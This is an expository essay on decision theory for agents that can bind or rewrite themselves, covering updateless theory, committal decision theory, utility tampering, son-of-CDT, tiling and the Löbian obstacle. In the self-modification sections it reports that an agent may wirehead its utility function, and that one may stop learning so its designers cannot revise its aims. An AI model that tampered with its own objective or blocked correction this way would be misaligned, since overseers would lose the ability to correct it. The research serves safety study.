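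An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter will pay, because paying would be a sign that the house has no termites. But an owner who pays receives the letter whenever the house has no termites, and loses an average of $199, of which $99 is payments and $100 is termite damage. An owner who never pays receives the letter only if there are termites, and loses an average of $100. Paying does not reduce the termite damage and only makes the letter more common, so an updateless owner refuses.

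An updateless judge would likewise set a stricter threshold for convicting on the prosecutor's evidence, because her threshold affects which test he runs. If she could recognise a witness whom nobody had selected, she would convict on that witness's testimony once the probability of guilt reached one half.

All these answers depend on the agent's prior being right about who responds to its policy. If the agent wrongly believes that an ordinary request for $10 comes from Omega, it will pay for a prize it never had a chance of winning. *UDT1.01* objects that discussions of updateless theory put an enormous amount of information about the environment into the prior without explaining how the agent could have acquired it.

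### Is a rule to blame if the agent could not bind itself?

Philosophers had already debated a similar question. In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered agents who lose because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) recounts one of their cases, in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

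Accepting one more piece makes Eve slightly better off whatever she does about the others, and it cannot turn a finite number of accepted pieces into an infinite one. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with 1 - 10 = -9. If she could commit at the start, she would choose to stop after, say, 100 pieces, and get almost the whole apple without being expelled.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is rational and nothing is wrong with her decision rule. In their view, the situation exploits her inability to bind herself. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: counterintuitive results do not count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would excuse an agent that refuses to pay in the mugging, as long as the agent would have bound itself to pay if it could.

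Meacham points out that the principle would also affect the debate between evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

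An evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more ($2) if she is going to win and loses less ($1) if she is going to lose. She expects to lose $7 over the series, while a causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. The evidential theorist could also have gained $7 by binding herself to bet on the Yankees before she heard any predictions, so the Binding Principle excuses her loss. It does not excuse the causal theorist's loss in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before she was born, because by the time she could bind herself, she would see no point in doing so.

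Meacham rejects the principle. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself is, he argues, only to say that she would have been fine in a different situation. He does accept that a decision rule is not at fault for a bad result that no rule could have avoided without binding. But other rules do avoid these results. His main example, which he calls committal decision theory, ranks complete strategies by

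CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ).

CS is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial probability for the possible world wᵢ, supposing it follows CS, and iu(wᵢ) is the initial utility of that world. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes, even if it never made a commitment. This is close to UDT 1.1, although Meacham's strategies depend on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options, while Dai's depend on inputs.

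Meacham, too, has to say which probabilities count as initial. He suggests they could be the first ones the agent ever had, or those it ought to have with no evidence. On the second reading, an agent could not justify refusing Omega by saying it had always been sure of heads.

The two sides disagree about whether **a bad result counts against a decision rule if another rule would have avoided it without the agent having to bind itself.** Meacham thinks it does, so he counts Eve's expulsion against standard decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think it does not, and blame her loss on a situation that exploits agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham stops short of endorsing committal decision theory. He thinks cases like Eve's make committal rules more attractive, but he grants that these rules also have counterintuitive results and that some form of standard decision theory may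 still be the most plausible. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose in advance from plans that it could rationally carry out at each step. Under the standard theory, Eve could rationally choose in advance to stop after 100 pieces, but she could not rationally carry out that plan, because declining any piece is a mistake when she is offered it. Under committal decision theory, she could also carry it out rationally, without any power to bind herself.

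An agent that can bind itself before the evidence arrives doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides would tell Eve to bind herself if she could. The dispute matters for an agent that meets Omega without having bound itself. Even then, acting as if bound doesn't always work as well as being bound, as one of Meacham's own examples shows. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so committal decision theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. If she could bind herself not to drink, she could go safely.

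## Would an agent that can rewrite itself change how it updates?

Eve could not bind herself, and Alice needed something to hold her to her plan. A program that can edit its own code can bind itself by replacing the procedure that will choose its later actions, including the part that forms its beliefs.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model such an agent. At each step t, it chooses a pair:

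aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁).

At each step, the agent's policy chooses both an outward act, ǎₜ, such as a chess move, and the policy that will make the next choice, πₜ₊₁. The environment returns an observation, and then the new policy takes over. Each policy is a function from the agent's whole history to its next choice, so it includes any updating the agent does along the way. An agent can remain unmodified by choosing its current policy again at every step.

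In this model, an agent modifies itself only if it replaces its policy for updating beliefs, for example with one that ignores bad news. Ordinary learning does not count, because an agent that conditionalizes follows the same policy throughout, even though its beliefs may change after every observation.

### When nobody else can read the program

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves that an ideal agent of this kind would leave itself alone. He defines the value of a policy π after a history h by two equations:

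v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao).

Here u is utility, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later steps, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and act a. The optimal agent, π\*, always chooses the act and next policy that together have the highest value.

According to Hibbard's proposition, π\* never chooses to modify itself if the agent can compute all these values, it changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and the environment "does not have access to the agent" except through "observations and actions".

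The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to another policy would be strictly better. The observations and their probabilities are the same under both policies, so the other policy's choice must be better than π\*'s after at least one observation. But π\*'s choice is the best one after every history, so no such policy exists.

For example, the agent with the free 80 per cent test could rewrite itself beforehand to bet on the claim regardless of the result, but its expected winnings would fall from 0.6 to 0.

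Hibbard's condition on access excludes the cases in which agents had a reason to fix a rule in advance. In his equations, the probability of an observation depends on the history and the outward act, but not on the policy the agent has just chosen for the next step. Suppose Alice can rewrite herself before playing Chicken, and she treats the probability of seeing the predictor dare as a fixed number d. Her expected payoff is then -d under her sensible policy and -10d if she always dares, so she never gains by rewriting. But if the predictor reads her new program before moving, d depends on what she writes, and rewriting raises her payoff from -1 to 0.

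The condition does allow others to respond to the agent's visible actions. If daring in early rounds would teach other drivers to swerve later, π\* would already call for daring in those rounds, and the agent would not need to rewrite itself to do it.

Opponents can also learn to predict an agent from its moves alone. Hibbard simulated matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player used a table to learn its opponent's habits, and the table grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. A player that chooses heads or tails at random with equal odds wins half its games however well its opponent predicts. An agent may therefore do better by making its choices less predictable than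 by improving its beliefs.

The proposition also does little to establish whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot use its present model of the world to recognise in advance that another model is more accurate. If it is sure that a coin is fair, it expects no benefit from adopting a model that gives heads an 80 per cent chance, even if that model is right. It has to learn a better model from past observations. Hibbard therefore treats changes to the predictive model as part of the agent's design, not as actions the agent chooses to gain utility.

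### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent that can change its utility function must have some way of judging what happens after the change. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, even after a rewrite.
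- A **realistic** agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for winning. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. If the agent keeps playing properly, it will average 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. If it rewrites its utility function, it will play carelessly and get a discounted total of 1 by the original function.

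| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | leave itself alone |

The hedonistic agent tampers with its utility function because it will be perfectly satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent has no motive to tamper, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between changing the function and leaving it alone. Only the realistic agent sees that its successor would stop trying to win after such a change.

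Everitt and colleagues prove that setting utility permanently to its maximum is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in how they modify it. A realistic agent with an optimal initial policy may still rewrite itself, but they prove that its successors will act as well as it would have, judged by its original utility function. This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds even if the agent breaks ties in favour of rewriting.

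The guarantee covers only situations the agent's actual choices can lead to, so a successor might still behave badly after a move the agent will never make. This is harmless if nobody can read the policy, but a predictor may respond to what an agent would do in situations that never arise, as Alice's predictor did.

Everitt and colleagues exclude such predictors with an assumption they call modification independence. Under this assumption, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next may depend on its past observations and outward actions, but not on how it has rewritten itself. They describe the assumption as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection from the environment. But it excludes the main strategic reason for an agent to rewrite itself when others can inspect its code. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each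 modification will do.

Even without a predictor, a realistic agent may have a reason to stop learning. Suppose its designers give it a provisional utility function and plan to change that function as the agent learns more about what they want. The agent judges the future by its current function, so it expects the changes to make its later actions worse. Everitt and colleagues warn that it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

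A design proposed by Daniel Dewey may avoid the first problem. The agent averages over many possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the evidence. Hibbard notes that this average is itself a single utility function that never changes. Learning changes only what the agent thinks will satisfy that function, so the agent does not have to protect its present aims from what it will learn.

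### When a predictor will read the new program

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes how Carl handles Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Carl follows causal decision theory (CDT), so he weighs only what his acts would cause. If p is his probability that the closed box contains $1,000,000, he values taking only that box at $1,000,000p and taking both boxes at $1,000 more. He therefore takes both, whatever p is. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so Carl gets $11,000 on average.

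Suppose Carl can rewrite himself today, and the predictor will read his program tomorrow. The rewrite will then affect what the predictor puts in the box. If he turns himself into an agent that takes one box, he can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If he doesn't rewrite himself, he can expect $11,000. So under causal decision theory, he should rewrite himself to take one box, even though he will then no longer follow that theory.

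AI researchers call the program he would write "son of CDT". According to *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, this program takes one box if the predictor examined it. If the predictor instead examined the original agent and worked out what program that agent would write, the program takes both. In the second case, Carl gains nothing by writing a program that takes one box, because the rewrite can't change what the predictor has already learned. A predictor who understands this expects the program to take both boxes and so leaves the box empty.

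The new program's choice depends on where the predictor got its information, not just on when it made the prediction. If the predictor uses an old copy of Carl's code, the new program takes both boxes even if the prediction comes after the rewrite. Arbital adds that any later successors keep the same cut-off, the moment when the original agent wrote the first new program.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same dependence on timing with a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other copy cooperates, a causal agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. If it could rewrite itself before being copied, it would cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too and each would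 get 2. If it could rewrite itself only after being copied, it would still defect.

This cut-off leaves the rewritten agent open to exploitation. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and a stock-trading agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He reads the agent's code and releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because paying costs it less than the virus would. If the agent could rewrite itself before he read its code, it would make itself refuse to pay, so he would not release the virus and the agent would lose nothing.

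In another version, the researcher already has the agent's original code and bases his prediction on it. If the agent treats the probability of an attack as a fixed number v, a program that pays loses $100 million × v on average, and one that refuses loses at least $150 million × v. The agent therefore writes a program that pays, and the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that follows CDT has a reason to rewrite itself before others examine its code, which can start a race to commit.

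As with Alice's plan to dare, the agent can rewrite itself for such cases without distorting its beliefs. The new program would resemble an updateless agent whose prior is whatever the original agent believed when it wrote the program. In the counterfactual mugging, a causal agent that rewrites itself before Omega tosses the coin and reads the program will write one that pays, for an expected gain of $45. If the agent has already seen heads before the rewrite, it will write a program that refuses to pay.

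### Does wanting to change show that the old rule was irrational?

A defender of causal decision theory can agree that Carl should rewrite himself and still deny that taking one box is rational. If a billionaire offered a million dollars to anyone who came to believe that the moon was made of cheese, it might be rational to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, a predictor that rewards irrational people can give a rational agent a reason to become irrational.

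One answer is to consider only fair problems, roughly those in which an agent's payoff depends on what it does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. The billionaire's offer is not fair in this sense, because the billionaire pays for a belief regardless of what the agent does. Newcomb's problem is fair, because an agent can get the million by any way of thinking that leads it to take one box. Keeping commitments is also more widely useful than holding the belief about the moon, because it can benefit an agent whenever others predict its behaviour.

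The defender can respond that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either. The predictor filled the box before the agent acted, so it rewarded a disposition to take one box, not the act. At the moment of choice, anyone who takes one box gives up $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* rejects this comparison between acts because it holds the predictor's forecast fixed, although the act and the forecast depend on the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every decision theory has its own way of imagining what would happen if the agent acted differently, and therefore its own sense of which act is better whatever happens. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility they get for the agents that follow them. An agent that follows their theory takes one box without having to rewrite itself first.

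**The two sides disagree about whether an agent's choice can count as a reason for a prediction that someone made earlier.** They do not disagree about what a causal agent would do if it could rewrite itself before the predictor looked. A designer who builds such an agent and gives it access to its own code should therefore not expect it to keep following causal decision theory, whichever side is right. But the dispute still affects what an agent should do when a predictor has an old copy of its code. (A separate question is whether an updateless agent can prove that it would never want to rewrite itself.)

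### When the agent makes mistakes

Hibbard's and Everitt's results assume that the agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption and keep modification independence. They study four defects:

- The agent's choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility.
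- Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its beliefs may be wrong, so that its probability for what it will observe next is off by up to ε.
- It may be too impatient, with a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*.

The next table gives their upper bounds on the value an agent with each defect may lose from step t onward. With a discount factor of γ, an agent can get a total value of at most 1/(1 - γ).

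| Defect | Bound without self-modification | Bound with self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, or 1/(1 - γ) if that is less (on average) |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 - γ) | the same |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 - γ) - 2/(1 - γ(1 - ε)) | the same |
| Too impatient | about (2(γ\*)ᵏ - 1)/(1 - γ\*), where γᵏ = 1/2 | the same |

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the maximum is 100, and the agent's choices fall short by at most 1. Without self-modification, the agent never loses more than 1 from any point onward. With self-modification, it could lose 2.7 after 100 steps, 20 after 300 steps, and everything after about 460. The loss grows faster with heavier discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the shortfall is still 1 per cent of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after about 44 steps.

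The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 100 that begins 460 steps from now counts as slightly less than 1 today, so an agent that tolerates a discounted loss of 1 may give itself a policy that will eventually fail completely. Tětek and colleagues argue that a small discounted loss is not very reassuring if the designers care about the long term and discounted the future only to make the calculations manageable.

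A rewrite can also be disastrous in an unlikely event while keeping the average loss small. In an example similar to one in the paper, an observation has a probability of 1 per cent, and the agent adopts a policy whose response to it loses 99 of a possible 100. The average loss is only 0.99, which is within the permitted error of 1.

The other three defects can reduce utility more, but the ability to self-modify does not raise the bounds on these losses. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step in the utility function can reduce utility by up to 2, and an error of 0.001 in beliefs can reduce it by up to 18. An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99 can lose about 87. It cares more about its first seven steps than about all later ones, so it may give up everything afterwards to do well in those seven. Agents with these defects still choose perfectly by their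 own standards, so they do not rewrite themselves in ways that look worse to them, but they also have no motive to correct the defect.

The effect of freezing a faulty rule therefore depends on the fault. If the rule contains a false belief or the wrong utility function, freezing it preserves the error and the losses it causes. If the agent knows the right aims and probabilities but chooses imperfectly, removing its power to rewrite itself can stop its performance from deteriorating, provided it will choose nearly optimally in every later situation. Freezing a policy that looks nearly optimal today does not ensure this, because choosing a policy to freeze is itself a rewrite, and the agent may overlook a distant or unlikely failure.

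These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody will correct it. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason precisely about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself.

### Which assumptions lead to which choice?

In the table, "worse" means worse by the agent's original utility function or, where the agent has a defect, by the correct one.

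| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Others see only the agent's acts, and it chooses perfectly and values rewrites realistically | Leave the rule alone |
| The agent has wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function but chooses perfectly by them, and nobody can read its program | Leave the rule alone, including its faults |
| A predictor will read the new program and respond to it | Fix it now |
| A causal agent faces a predictor that uses an old copy of its program | Leave the rule alone when dealing with that predictor |
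| A realistic agent expects learning to change its utility function | Fix it now, by ceasing to learn |
| The agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have | Rewriting makes things worse |
| The agent ignores how a rewrite will affect its later acts | Rewriting may make things worse by accident |
| The agent discounts the future and chooses imperfectly | Rewriting may make things worse, and the possible loss grows over time |

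## Can an agent show that it has no reason to rewrite its own rule?

Carl, the causal agent who expected a predictor to read his program, had good reason to replace his decision rule. AI researchers say that a design tiles if an agent with that design does not want its later selves to have a different one. Causal decision theory therefore does not tile. The name comes from the way a single tile can repeat across a plane.

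Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. A design tiles if earlier selves trust later ones. Whether an agent trusts its later self depends on which modifications are available. The same definition covers trust between different agents, such as a person deciding whether to leave a choice to an AI system.

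An updateless agent is a natural candidate for tiling because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it should gain nothing from a commitment. But when Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust* in 2025, they knew of no published proof that updateless agents tile.

### Agents that act on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that reason by logical proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will face situations the agent cannot foresee, so the agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one. It needs a general proof that everything the successor does will be safe. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the successor's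 conclusions will be true.

The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the agent must also prove in T that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. Anyone who relies on T would accept this implication. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T can prove X itself. The agent can therefore prove the implication only for actions it could already prove safe without the successor. If T proved the implication for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including the harmful ones.

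The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Suppose T proves that any X it can prove is true. If T proved L, it would also prove that it had proved L. Together these would give a proof of X, so by supposition X would be true. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then X". That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore also proves X.

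Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid it by giving its successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but each generation would then have to reason in a weaker system than the one before. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a post by James Payor, looks for a smaller fix. It shows that a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe cannot prove itself safe, then adjusts the rule so that the program can trust itself.

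Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect its successor's choices to be at least as good as any the agent could impose, so it does not need a proof that the successor is always right. Armstrong did not show that such an agent would tile, but Demski and colleagues set out to do so.

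A researcher could also avoid the problem by never letting the agent rewrite the top level of its learning algorithm. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, Demski's account of his research programme, suggests assuming such a fixed level because the Löbian obstacle makes the work much harder. Demski and colleagues prefer not to rely on this restriction. They expect powerful AI systems to be able to access their own code, and would want a tiling result as a precaution even if they thought they had ruled that out.

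### Taking the rewrites out of a policy

Demski and colleagues give the agent two kinds of action, ordinary and self-modifying. A self-modifying action a forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain other observations. It has an ordinary counterpart, â, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot modifies itself by altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is to pretend convincingly to solder.

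The effective policy is what the agent will do once its rewrites have taken effect. One finds it by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin, writing the forced responses into the policy, and repeating until no rewrites remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single answer. This assumption excludes rewrites that loop forever or whose result depends on their order. Every rewrite must also be certain to work.

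For example, suppose an agent knows in the morning that Omega will play the counterfactual mugging with it that afternoon. Omega will flip a coin, ask the agent for $10 if it lands heads, and give the agent $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid after heads. In the morning, the agent can do nothing, rewire itself to pay, or pretend to rewire itself.

| Morning action | Planned answer to Omega | Effective answer | Expected value |
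|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | refuse | refuse | $0 |
| Do nothing | pay | pay | $45 |
| Pretend to rewire | refuse | refuse | $0 |
| Pretend to rewire | pay | pay | $45 |
| Rewire | refuse | pay | $45 |
| Rewire | pay | pay | $45 |

A causal agent would rewire itself because it would otherwise refuse to pay, and the change is worth $45 to it, whereas an agent that would pay anyway gains nothing from rewiring.

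The theorem for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, generalises this example. It needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then Eₚ(u | π\* = π₁) = Eₚ(u | π\* = π₂).

If a policy π includes a rewrite, its effective policy, eff(π), contains none. Removing rewrites from eff(π) therefore changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π), and by Policy Fairness π and eff(π) are worth the same. Since every policy with a rewrite has an equally good counterpart without one, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. In the table, four policies tie at $45, and two of them include rewiring, so a designer who wanted the agent not to rewrite itself would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

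### Paying an agent for how it thinks

Policy Fairness allows a predictor to read the agent's program, but only to work out what the agent will do. The updateless result therefore covers the predictors that Everitt and colleagues had to exclude.

The assumption fails if somebody cares how the agent reaches its answer. Suppose an inspector pays $20 to any agent whose answer to Omega is wired in. Rewiring is worth $65, while pretending to rewire and then paying is still worth $45, so UDT 1.1 will rewire itself even though the two policies have the same effective behaviour. A $20 fine for agents that work out their answer afresh would have the same effect.

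Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for tiling. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for running on a particular type of processor. In a later essay, *Coherent care*, Demski builds a similar restriction into his definition of a decision problem. The problem can depend on what the agent's decision procedure chooses in different situations, but not on the procedure's source code.

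An inspector can have a good reason to prefer one way of thinking over another. A trading partner might be able to check a short, hard-wired promise but not a long calculation that leads to the same act. If the partner deals only with agents it can check, an updateless agent has reason to replace its calculation with the promise. So it is reasonable to assume fairness when the predictor can follow any calculation, but much less reasonable when an ordinary partner can check only some of them.

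### Trusting a choice before making it

The proof for UDT 1.1 is short because the agent works out its response to every possible observation in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent could not work out all those responses in advance. They want theorems that satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, under which a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do and must trust it on more general grounds.

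UDT 1.0 is a better fit because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. In the red and green button example, an agent that expects to press red on the other turn presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green on the other turn, it would get the full $10. The agent would take this option, so UDT 1.0 does not tile here.

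The first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which states that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's corresponding response. The buttons violate this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green once looks worse. The proof first uses Policy Fairness to show that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that each response in the effective policy is as good as the corresponding actual response, and none of the effective policy's responses is a rewrite.

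Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes too much. The agent trusts itself because the theorem stipulates that its choices fit together, not because of anything it knows about how it chooses. Their second theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions, each of which the table applies to the agent waiting for Omega.

| Assumption | What it demands | Before the mugging |
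|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force another rewrite | Rewiring changes only the answer to Omega |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as its harmless twin when the agent would give the forced response anyway | Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and paying |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from leaving the later response to "whatever is best" as from the best pair of responses it could specify | It expects at least $45 from its best answer, even if it has not worked out what that answer is |
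| Action Coordination | The agent is sure that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair | Paying looks best on its own, and is best alongside either ordinary morning action |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is sure that it will give whatever response UDT 1.0 recommends | It knows that it will choose by that rule when Omega asks |

("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) With these assumptions, the agent can conclude that it has no reason to rewire itself. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then paying, which cannot be worth more than the best pair of ordinary morning action and later answer. The agent expects at least as much as that best pair if it chooses the later answer by its usual rule, and it knows that it will follow that rule.

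### Does a rewrite count as the same decision?

Fine-Grained Fairness treats forcing an act now as equivalent to choosing it later. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a case that challenges this. Alice and Bob each pick a successor, which can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can pick either a successor that never pays or an updateless one, and neither side observes anything about the other. Alice is sure that two updateless successors would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will pick an updateless successor. But she believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

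An updateless successor would pay. It calculates that paying is worth $4, with a 50 per cent chance of receiving $10, and that not paying is worth nothing, because Bob's updateless successor would then not pay either. Alice expects Bob's updateless successor to reason the same way and pay, whatever she does.

| Alice's successor | Value by the successor's calculation | Value by Alice's calculation |
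|---|---|---|
| Pays | $4 | $4 |
| Does not pay | $0 | $5 |

Alice therefore picks the successor that never pays. She uses evidential decision theory, but a commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT*, another of Demski's essays, argues that the same problem prevents updateless agents from tiling. An agent's later decision may be correlated with other agents' choices even if its earlier decision is not, and the earlier self will not want the later self to act on correlations that only the later decision has.

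Demski replies that the question is always when a design tiles, not whether it does. Excluding the counterexample requires assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that forces it. He regards any difference between the two as a difference in how the agent thinks, which fairness assumptions are meant to exclude. The commenter agrees that this assumption would remove the counterexample but thinks it assumes a lot. For example, a person who programs an AI system to act a certain way probably makes decisions that resemble other people's. If the system became superintelligent and faced the same choice a thousand years later, its decision would probably resemble those of other superintelligences.

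The commenter's argument seems strong for successors that think very differently from their makers. Demski's assumption is easier to accept for an agent that makes a small change to itself and runs again the next day, because the agents that resemble it will probably still resemble it after the change.

### How good will the choice be?

Demski and colleagues call their theorems mathematical sketches and describe the limits on rewriting as severe. A real program could edit thousands of responses at once or change the procedure that makes later edits. They expect that a better proof could allow more kinds of rewriting, but not all. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never gets to see all the consequences.

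They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. In the mugging, suppose the agent has not done the calculation and gives paying an 80 per cent chance of being best. It then values doing nothing in the morning at 0.8 × $45 = $36 and rewiring at $45, so it prefers to rewire even though it would have paid anyway. To avoid this, it must already expect $45 from its later answer. Since only paying is worth $45, it can be sure of that value only if it already knows the answer. The Vingean Principle was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

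An unreviewed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax this assumption. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε, and shows that the agent's preference for a rewrite can then be no greater than ε. In the example, ε is $9, and the agent prefers rewiring by exactly that amount. The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns what they are worth. In one version of the result, the agent's average preference for rewriting falls to zero if it tries every pair of responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds.

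This is progress on the chess problem, but the result holds only on average, so the agent may still prefer to rewrite itself in an occasional round. If the change is permanent, one such round is enough for the agent to lose its original rule. The manuscript still limits each rewrite to one changed response, and its method of learning by trial doesn't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

Demski has been working on a different improvement. In published notes, Demski (2025) says that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate, and that this became the starting point for a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*. In *Coherent care*, Demski says he is still gathering his thoughts for the next theorem.

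### Committing to beliefs that the agent has not thought through

The chess move causes difficulty because the agent has not finished thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it requires a coherent agent to give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, however long the proof. A real agent may be unsure whether a distant digit of π is even. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty, and they think a realistic tiling theorem has to deal with it.

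They start from logical induction, a framework that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. In a Dutch book argument, the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does, except that he can see every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. An agent with limited computing power cannot guarantee that it will avoid losing to such a bookmaker. Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs with limited running time bet on mathematical claims, and it requires that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices improve over time as the programs bet against mistakes.

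The framework barely constrains the early prices. This hardly matters for an agent that acts on its latest beliefs, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest ones. Suppose a logical inductor starts out 90 per cent confident that 1,001 is prime. It is equally confident of this conditional on a calculation showing that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, because it has not yet learned that having such factors rules out being prime. The policy that looks best from these beliefs is to bet on 1,001 being prime even after finding its factors. The inductor would soon correct its prices, but an agent committed to the first ones would keep making the bet.

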